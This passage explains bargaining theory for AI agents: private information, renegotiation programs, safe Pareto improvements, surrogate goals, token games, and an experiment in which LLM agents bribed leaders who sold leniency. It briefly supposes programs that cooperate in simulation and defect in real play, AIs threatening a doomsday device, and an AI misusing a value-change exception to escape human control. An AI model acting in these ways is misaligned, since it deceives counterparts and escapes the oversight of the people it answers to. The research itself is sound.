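Country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong, but country 1 does not. Suppose the territory is worth 1, fighting costs each side 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.3 if weak and 0.7 if strong. A weak country 2 expects 0.2 from war and a strong one expects 0.6. If country 1 thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below two thirds, it does best to offer only 0.2. A strong country 2 rejects that offer and they fight, with expected payoffs of 0.2 for country 1 and 0.6 for country 2.

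Country 2 could let inspectors verify its strength. Country 1 would then offer 0.6 to avoid a war. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in country 2's defences, and country 1 would gain by attacking it. If this attack reduced country 2's payoff by 0.2, it would end up with 0.4, so it prefers to keep the weak point secret and fight.

Country 2 can solve this by revealing its secrets only if country 1 has already committed to offering a strong opponent 0.7 and not exploiting its weak point. If country 2 is strong, the two countries then avoid the war and get 0.3 and 0.7 respectively, each 0.1 more than from fighting. If country 2 is weak, it cannot claim the larger share, because the inspectors would discover that it is weak.

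Country 2 would not need this condition if inspectors could verify its strength without seeing the weak point. A strong country would let them in, and country 1 would conclude that any country that refused was weak. The difficulty arises when the inspection that verifies strength also reveals the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that software agents may face the same difficulty if they can prove one fact only by handing over all their code.

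A folk theorem holds for commitments of this kind. Players can support every feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure against punishment, given what they know. These outcomes include efficient ones that would be impossible if players could not verify each other's private information, but, as before, they also include many bad ones. If one player departs from the agreement, the others share their private information with each other and hide it from that player, which can make the punishment more severe.

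DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed programs that can do this approximately by simulating each other. Like Oesterheld's simulating program, each has a small chance of acting without waiting for the others. When this happens, it reveals its information and cooperates, which leaves a slight risk that another player will exploit the information. The programs must also be unable to tell whether they are in a simulation. Otherwise, one could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

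### When visible conduct makes things worse

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reports an experiment with groups of AI agents in which making conduct visible often made matters worse, even though it might seem a safer kind of transparency because it lets a group see who is cheating.

The experiment consisted of 4,320 games of 15 rounds. In each round, five agents received 10 points each and chose how much to put into a common pool, which grew and was divided equally. Each point contributed raised the group's total but returned less than a point to the contributor. One agent was the leader and could fine the others. In most games, agents could also pay the leader. In some games, a scripted player contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round.

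Disclosure let everyone see past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines. All the other agents in a game used the same model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. Every leader was told to maximise its own payoff. Some were also told to maximise the group's earnings, and some of these were told to put the group first if the two aims conflicted.

The next table shows the group's average earnings per round when payments were possible. The average would have been 50 if nobody had contributed or paid fines, and 125 if everyone had contributed everything.

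| Model and leader's aim | No scripted player: hidden | No scripted player: disclosed | Scripted player: hidden | Scripted player: disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, own payoff | 84.7 | 78.5 (−7.3%) | 72.2 | 61.2 (−15.2%) |
| GPT, group earnings too | 79.7 | 78.5 (−1.5%) | 66.7 | 58.5 (−12.4%) |
| GPT, group first | 91.8 | 90.0 (−2.0%) | 74.7 | 72.1 (−3.5%) |
| Claude, own payoff | 73.7 | 76.5 (+3.7%) | 60.7 | 58.0 (−4.5%) |
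| Claude, group earnings too | 72.4 | 73.0 (+0.8%) | 60.2 | 56.5 (−6.1%) |
| Claude, group first | 63.2 | 69.0 (+9.1%) | 61.5 | 56.2 (−8.6%) |

Changes of less than 4% could easily be due to chance. Disclosure therefore clearly helped in only one case, when Claude leaders put the group first and there was no scripted player. It clearly reduced earnings in five of the six cases with a scripted player.

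In the GPT groups, when conduct was hidden and there was no scripted player, leaders who pursued only their own payoff fined non-contributors who offered them nothing an average of 7.7 points, and those who offered a payment 1.8 points. With disclosure, everyone could see this leniency, offers to these leaders quadrupled, and contributions fell by 22%.

Claude agents almost never offered payments, so bribery doesn't explain their losses. Under two of the three kinds of leader, they contributed less when they could see that the scripted player contributed nothing, even though leaders could fine that player. Because agents saw their peers' conduct and the leader's decisions together, the experiment cannot establish which discouraged them.

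The experiment tested the effect of making past conduct visible. Nobody could make a binding commitment, so disclosure gave the agents evidence about what others might do next but didn't restrict what they could do. A leader verifiably bound to fine every non-contributor could not have sold leniency, but none of the games included one.

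## Renegotiation and other ways to reduce the damage

Better rules and more reliable checks can make incompatible demands rarer, but parties may still make them if they commit without seeing each other's choices. Another approach lets the parties demand whatever they like and changes only what happens when their demands conflict.

In the prize game, both parties would prefer an equal split to a fight, but a party that expects the other to accept its demand for 6 has no reason to settle for 5. The two may also disagree about what is fair, as in the fuel example. They can avoid both problems by keeping their demands and agreeing only to replace the fight with something less destructive. For instance, two countries could avoid the damage of a war over territory by holding a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would have.

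Such an agreement is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. The lottery qualifies as long as the countries make the same demands as before, because it changes the outcome only if they clash. An equal split of the prize does not qualify, because it is worse for a party that would otherwise have got 6.

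### Delegates who treat a harmless clash as a war

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each country decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. The next table gives their payoffs when both countries raise an army or neither does.

| Who demands the desert | Both have armies | Neither has an army |
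|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first country | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second country | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Raising an army is therefore better whatever the other country does, so both raise one and risk a war.

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts, and neither parliament knows how likely the commissions are to go to war. The parliaments can still do better by changing the commissions' instructions, on condition that both make the same change. Under the new instructions, the commissions may not raise armies and must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3, perhaps because their pay depends on it.

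The commissions now face the same choice as before, with the same payoffs to themselves. If both would have demanded the desert with armies, both now demand it without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose a dominated action, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions or the scale of the payoffs. It does not require an estimate of the chance of war.

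The artificial penalty is necessary because, if the parliaments only banned armies, demanding the desert would become each commission's dominant action. Both would demand it and each country would get 1, leaving a country that would otherwise have got 2 worse off.

Sometimes one party can make a safe improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource and choose between projects. The first robot is tempted to steal the resource, so the second restricts access, which makes both less efficient. The first robot's owner can commit it not to steal and have it value each outcome as it would have valued the corresponding outcome with theft. The second robot then no longer needs to restrict access, and both robots choose the same projects as they would have before.

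### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues showed how programs that read each other can make a safe improvement without delegates who have artificial goals. Each player starts with a *default program*, the one it would otherwise have submitted, and places it inside a *renegotiation program*. This also contains a rule that assigns to each outcome another that is at least as good for both players. The program runs as follows:

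1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it is not, run the default program against it and take the action that results.
2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both programs' rules to that outcome.
4. If the two rules give the same new outcome, play one's own part in it.
5. If they give different outcomes, play one's own part in the outcome from step 2.

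In the Scheduling Game, two stubborn programs picked different slots and both people got 0. Suppose Row and Column use those programs as the defaults in renegotiation programs whose rules replace any mismatch with Slot 3. The defaults would pick Slots 1 and 2, so the renegotiation programs both pick Slot 3 instead, and each person gets 1. If Column's default had picked the same slot as Row's, the rules would not have changed that outcome and Row would still have got 3.

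The replacement can still be a conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs keep both demands but replace the doomsday device with an ordinary struggle for control, which is far less destructive.

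### Why a player would agree to renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that Row never expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate, provided that Row is certain Column's program will not punish this willingness. Unless the two programs actually renegotiate, each must treat the other's renegotiation program exactly as it would treat the default program inside it.

Under this assumption, only three things can happen. If Column's program does not renegotiate, the outcome is the same as with Row's default. If it renegotiates but its rule gives a different outcome from Row's, both programs play their defaults. If the rules agree, Row gets at least as much as it would from the defaults. Row therefore has no reason to leave renegotiation out, and DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a player who is indifferent will include it.

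The assumption excludes some natural programs. In the Scheduling Game, Column's flexible program yields to Row only if the text of Row's program is exactly "always Slot 1". If Row puts that program inside a renegotiation program, the text no longer matches and Column's program picks Slot 2. Row then gets 0 instead of 3. To avoid this, Column's program would have to recognise "always Slot 1" as the default inside Row's program.

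### Agreeing without choosing one improvement

Renegotiation can bring back the original bargaining problem. Row might want to resolve every mismatch by meeting at Slot 1, while Column wants Slot 2. Their rules would then conflict, and both players would get 0.

To deal with this *selection problem*, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of acceptable improvements. If the two sets overlap, a fixed *selection rule* picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. If they don't, the defaults apply. The players need to use the same rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because they can offset any difference between rules by adjusting their sets.

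Suppose the players may use lotteries over the slots, and Row accepts any improvement that gives Row at most 3 and Column at most 1. If Column's set is the mirror image of Row's, the sets overlap only where neither player gets more than 1, so the players get 1 each. If Column's program also accepts Slot 1, the selection rule can choose it and Row gets 3. Row can therefore accept a modest compromise without giving up its chance of a better one, and the compromise never gives Column more than it would get by conceding Slot 1.

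Row's set has to depend on Column's program so that Row can include 1, 1 only where it helps. If Row accepted 1, 1 whatever Column's program was, the selection rule might pick it even when the sets already overlapped at an outcome better for Row.

With these programs, each player gets at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the resulting pair of payoffs the *Pareto meet minimum*. The efficient outcomes of the Scheduling Game range from 3, 1 to 1, 3, so each player is guaranteed 1. The argument runs as follows:

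1. Suppose Row's program would reach an outcome that gives somebody less than this minimum.
2. Row adds improvements that give Row at least its own minimum. None of them gives Column more than the larger of its minimum and what it would already have got.
3. If Column's program accepts none of the additions, the outcome stays the same. If it accepts some, the selection rule picks an outcome at least as good for both as before.
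4. Row therefore loses nothing by adding them, and the same is true of Column. Once both have added them, their sets overlap at an outcome that gives each at least the minimum.

Step 3 requires Row to be certain that Column's program will not respond to the additions by withdrawing outcomes that Row wanted. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the additions give Column no new advantage to exploit. The selection rule must also be *transitive*, which here means that adding outcomes better for both players than the current choice cannot make the new choice worse for either. The players submit their programs independently, and each program can read the other exactly. Apart from the certainty required in Step 3, the players' beliefs about each other's programs can be wrong.

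The guarantee's value depends on the game. In the prize game, the lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is 4, so each party would get at least 4 instead of the 0 that a fight would give them. But if the parties could also give the whole prize to one of them, that lowest payoff would be 0. The guarantee would then be no better than a fight that destroyed the prize, although it would still help if fighting also made them lose something they already had.

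### Why the guarantee cannot be much higher

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that renegotiating repeatedly, with each round starting from the last round's result, may leave players barely above the minimum in bargaining games where they can't both get their favourite outcome. For any amount, however small, there are beliefs under which every round improves the outcome but the players still end up no more than that amount above the minimum.

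Their proof works by making each player too optimistic about the other. Suppose the Scheduling Game has ten rounds of renegotiation. Row expects that in the last round, the most Column will let Row get is either 3 or 2.9, with equal probability. In earlier rounds, Row expects this limit to rise in equal steps from 1.

Row's best plan is to raise its offer to Column by 0.01 a round, from 1 to 1.1. The outcome (2.9, 1.1) is efficient, so this offer is just enough for Row to get 2.9 from the tougher kind of Column. If Row offered less, it would get at most 2.71 from that kind and 3 from the other, for an average below 2.86. Row would gain nothing by offering more.

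Column has the same beliefs with the roles reversed, and follows the same plan. Each player's actual program allows the other player only 0.01 more per round, so both finish with 1.1, although each expected at least 2.9. Every round improves the outcome, and neither player has any reason, given its beliefs, to offer more.

### Cheaper conflict can encourage higher demands

The definition of a safe Pareto improvement compares outcomes with the parties' strategies held fixed. But if a clash becomes less damaging, the parties may choose more aggressive strategies. DiGiovanni compares this to *moral hazard*, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks.

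In the prize game, making a clash less damaging can make the parties much more likely to commit. Suppose a clash gives each party *k* instead of 0 and both know it. If the other party commits with probability *p*, committing yields an average of 6(1 − *p*) + *kp*, while waiting still yields 5 − *p*. The probability of committing in the randomised equilibrium therefore rises from 1/5 to 1/(5 − *k*).

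| What a clash gives each party | How the parties set their demands | Chance that each commits | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Knowing this | 1/5 | 4.8 |
| 3 | Knowing this | 1/2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | Knowing this | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | As if a clash gave 0 | 1/5 | 4.96 |

If renegotiation raises the payoff from a clash to 4, committing carries no risk, because giving way guarantees only 4 as well. Both parties then always commit and get 4 each, compared with 4.8 without renegotiation. Neither gains by refusing to renegotiate, because it would then get 0 from the clash. Renegotiation helps if the parties would have clashed anyway out of overconfidence, because it then raises their payoffs from 0 to 4.

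A party might therefore renegotiate only with opponents whose demands have not risen because of it. DiGiovanni proposes two versions of this condition:

- *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if its counterpart had not taken part in the improvement.
- *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not take part.

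An agent that always demands 60% satisfies participation independence. It violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other party would not take part. Players who submit programs simultaneously automatically satisfy participation independence, because neither can react to the other's choice.

DiGiovanni leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. It seems to matter, since the parties in the table's second and third rows satisfy participation independence and still end up worse off than they would without renegotiation. Also, an agent that would have made the same demands with no prospect of an improvement creates no extra conflict with opponents who refuse to use one.

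The programs behind the guarantee have a related flaw, which DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing. They offer the minimum to any opponent that uses the same kind of program, so an opponent has little to lose by negotiating more aggressively. Withdrawing the offer from opponents who do this seems to solve the problem, but DiGiovanni has yet to confirm it formally. The assumption that nobody will punish renegotiation could also fail if agents base their demands on coarse facts, such as whether an opponent renegotiates at all.

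### Surrogate goals

A target of extortion can also reduce the damage by adopting a *surrogate goal*, in which it comes to value something new so that extorters threaten that instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post the following year. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

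In the payment game, A threatens to harm B unless B pays 3. Suppose B pays 70% of the time. B then builds an agent to act for it. The agent minds the deletion of a worthless file as much as the original harm, and it is as likely to pay when A threatens the file as when A threatens B. A loses slightly less by deleting the file than by harming B.

| | Threat to harm B | Threat to delete the file |
|---|---|---|
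| Chance that A gets paid | 70% | 70% |
| Cost to A if B refuses | 1 | 0.9 |
| Real harm to B if B refuses | 5 | 0 |
| A's average payoff | 1.8 | 1.83 |
| B's average payoff | −3.6 | −2.1 |

A prefers to threaten the file because A collects just as often and loses less when the threat fails. B still pays as often as before, but a failed threat no longer does B any real harm. Refusing all threats would also save B the payments if A could verify the refusal in time. When A can't, a surrogate goal limits the damage.

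B can do this without adopting new values. DiGiovanni describes a more general policy called *concession equivalence*, under which B is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible original threat that is slightly worse for A to carry out. If B gave in only 69% of the time when A threatened the file, A would average 1.79 and go back to the original threat.

B has more room for error when A loses less by carrying out the surrogate threat. If A lost only 0.5 by deleting the file, A would prefer that threat as long as B paid at least 66% of the time. But A would also threaten targets who refuse more often. A makes the original threat only if B refuses less than 75% of the time. With the file, that limit rises to about 77% if A loses 0.9 by deleting it, and to 86% if A loses 0.5. A target whose refusal rate is between the old limit and the new one would have faced no threats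 without the surrogate goal, so DiGiovanni calls the method an approximate safe improvement.

It also matters when an agent adopts the surrogate goal. If it does so before deciding what to concede, it still has something to lose when it is threatened. If it makes its bargaining commitments first, it may make them more recklessly because it expects any harm to fall on the surrogate goal instead of its original goals.

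### Token games and checks after the event

Surrogate goals and the desert commissions' artificial penalty both require the other side to verify what an agent really wants. That may be possible for software, but it is very hard when people make the decisions themselves. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that are easier to check, because anyone who watches the game can see afterwards whether the players kept them. Courts or a concern for reputation can enforce such promises without anyone having to examine the players' reasoning.

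The main example is a dispute over a newly navigable seaway. Each country can claim the unowned part by making a diplomatic announcement or by using its navy.

| | Column announces | Column sends its navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Row announces** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Row sends its navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Each country could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but it always does better to claim only the unowned part. If both claimed everything, one with its navy and the other by announcement, they would get 8 and −1. This total of 7 is the highest in the game, so if each country expects nearly 5 from sending its navy, no single outcome can satisfy both.

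They can instead play a *token game*. Each country secretly writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words have no effect on their own, but the countries have promised to carry out a particular lottery over real actions for each pair of words. The lotteries give these average payoffs:

| | Column writes "announce" | Column writes "navy" |
|---|---|---|
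| **Row writes "announce"** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| **Row writes "navy"** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

For example, if only Row writes "navy", a lottery gives Row the payoff of 8 with probability two thirds and Column the payoff of 8 otherwise. Row averages 5 and Column averages 2. If both write "navy", they have an even chance of the original war, at −10 each, and of joint control, at 2 each. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for this outcome, but only −4 fits the formula below.)

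Each payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2. This rescaling doesn't change the players' incentives, so they should write down whatever they would otherwise have done. Everyone then gets at least as much as before. An observer needs to check only the papers, the public lottery and the actions that follow.

With weaker verification, the token clash must still be harmful enough to deter the countries, because they know what each outcome is worth to them, whereas the desert commissions could treat a harmless clash as a war. When the token clash occurs, the countries still go to war half the time. However, the token game avoids the problem of rising demands, because sending the navy is no more tempting than before.

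Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider two other kinds of promise. In *disarmament*, players give up certain actions. This is not always safe, as the ban on armies in the desert showed, and deciding whether a game has a safe version is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every game. With *default-conditional commitments*, players credibly reveal what they would have done and promise to act on the result. If every player can do this, a safe improvement exists whenever the original game, leaving aside dominated actions, could end inefficiently. The promise is easy to check afterwards, but proving what one would have done may take as much transparency as delegation.

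*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments to token games. In one version of Chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash, and Column can also concede completely, which gives Row 8 and Column 0. Column would never choose this in the original game, but payments let the drivers make use of it. If Row drives straight and Column swerves in the token game, Column actually concedes and Row pays Column 3. Row then gets 5 and Column gets 3, compared with 5 and 1 in the original game. If both drive straight in the token game, each loses 2 on average instead of 9.

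Players can gain from being able to destroy some of their own payoff. In some games, an outcome that helps one player would help the other too much to preserve the original incentives, and destroying the excess restores them. The players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the token outcome. Such contracts make safe improvements possible in almost every game where the players' total payoff can vary. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that these additions, especially payments between players, made safe improvements substantially larger and more common than earlier methods did.

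The same reasoning can help someone who sets up a game for others. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) studies how to choose between two games without predicting how people will play either one.

### Why compare only with the default?

An improvement on the default may not be a party's best option. In the desert example, the new instructions are better for both countries than leaving the commissions to play the original game. But a parliament that can bind its commission could instead order it to send an army and demand the desert whatever happens. If the other country learned of this order in time and gave way, the first country would get 2 for certain. A parliament would need a reason beyond the improvement on the default to give up that chance.

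Oesterheld raised this problem as a gap in the theoretical justification for safe improvements. According to DiGiovanni, renegotiation programs are one attempt to close this gap, because they can contain any default program. A parliament that prefers the aggressive order can put it inside a renegotiation program and still avoid some of the damage if it meets an equally stubborn opponent. This answer assumes that opponents will not punish renegotiation.

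Another reply is that a party could decide whether to adopt a surrogate goal before it considers other commitments. It would compare bargaining with and without the surrogate goal, leaving its later choices open. This works only if the party has not already bound itself in some other way.

### The 2026 agenda and current AI models

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe improvements by default, but thinks they or their developers might rule these methods out by mistake. An AI might hastily make a commitment that leaves no room for renegotiation. Developers might also forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

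DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is left to consult, and considers the added risk minimal. That judgement depends on the AI applying the exception honestly, because an AI that wanted to escape human control could misuse it.

The agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, has three parts. Researchers will test whether AI models endorse commitments that needlessly rule out safe improvements, or fail to look for alternatives when they have time. They will also study when agents have an incentive to take part, including when one commits before the other. Finally, they will prepare to hand some of the theoretical work to AI systems. A planned appeal to AI companies will cite historical precedents such as single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies.

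There is still little evidence on current models. DiGiovanni reported in the agenda an informal impression that the models available in early 2026 were mostly poor at reasoning about safe improvements, even with substantial background material, though they helped with some tasks. A later guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), explains how to test models and which mistakes should count as unambiguous.

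The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on the first tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out safe improvements, but gives no failure rates. The organisation was also building a benchmark to measure how well models understand and reason about the subject, and said a staff shortage was slowing the work.
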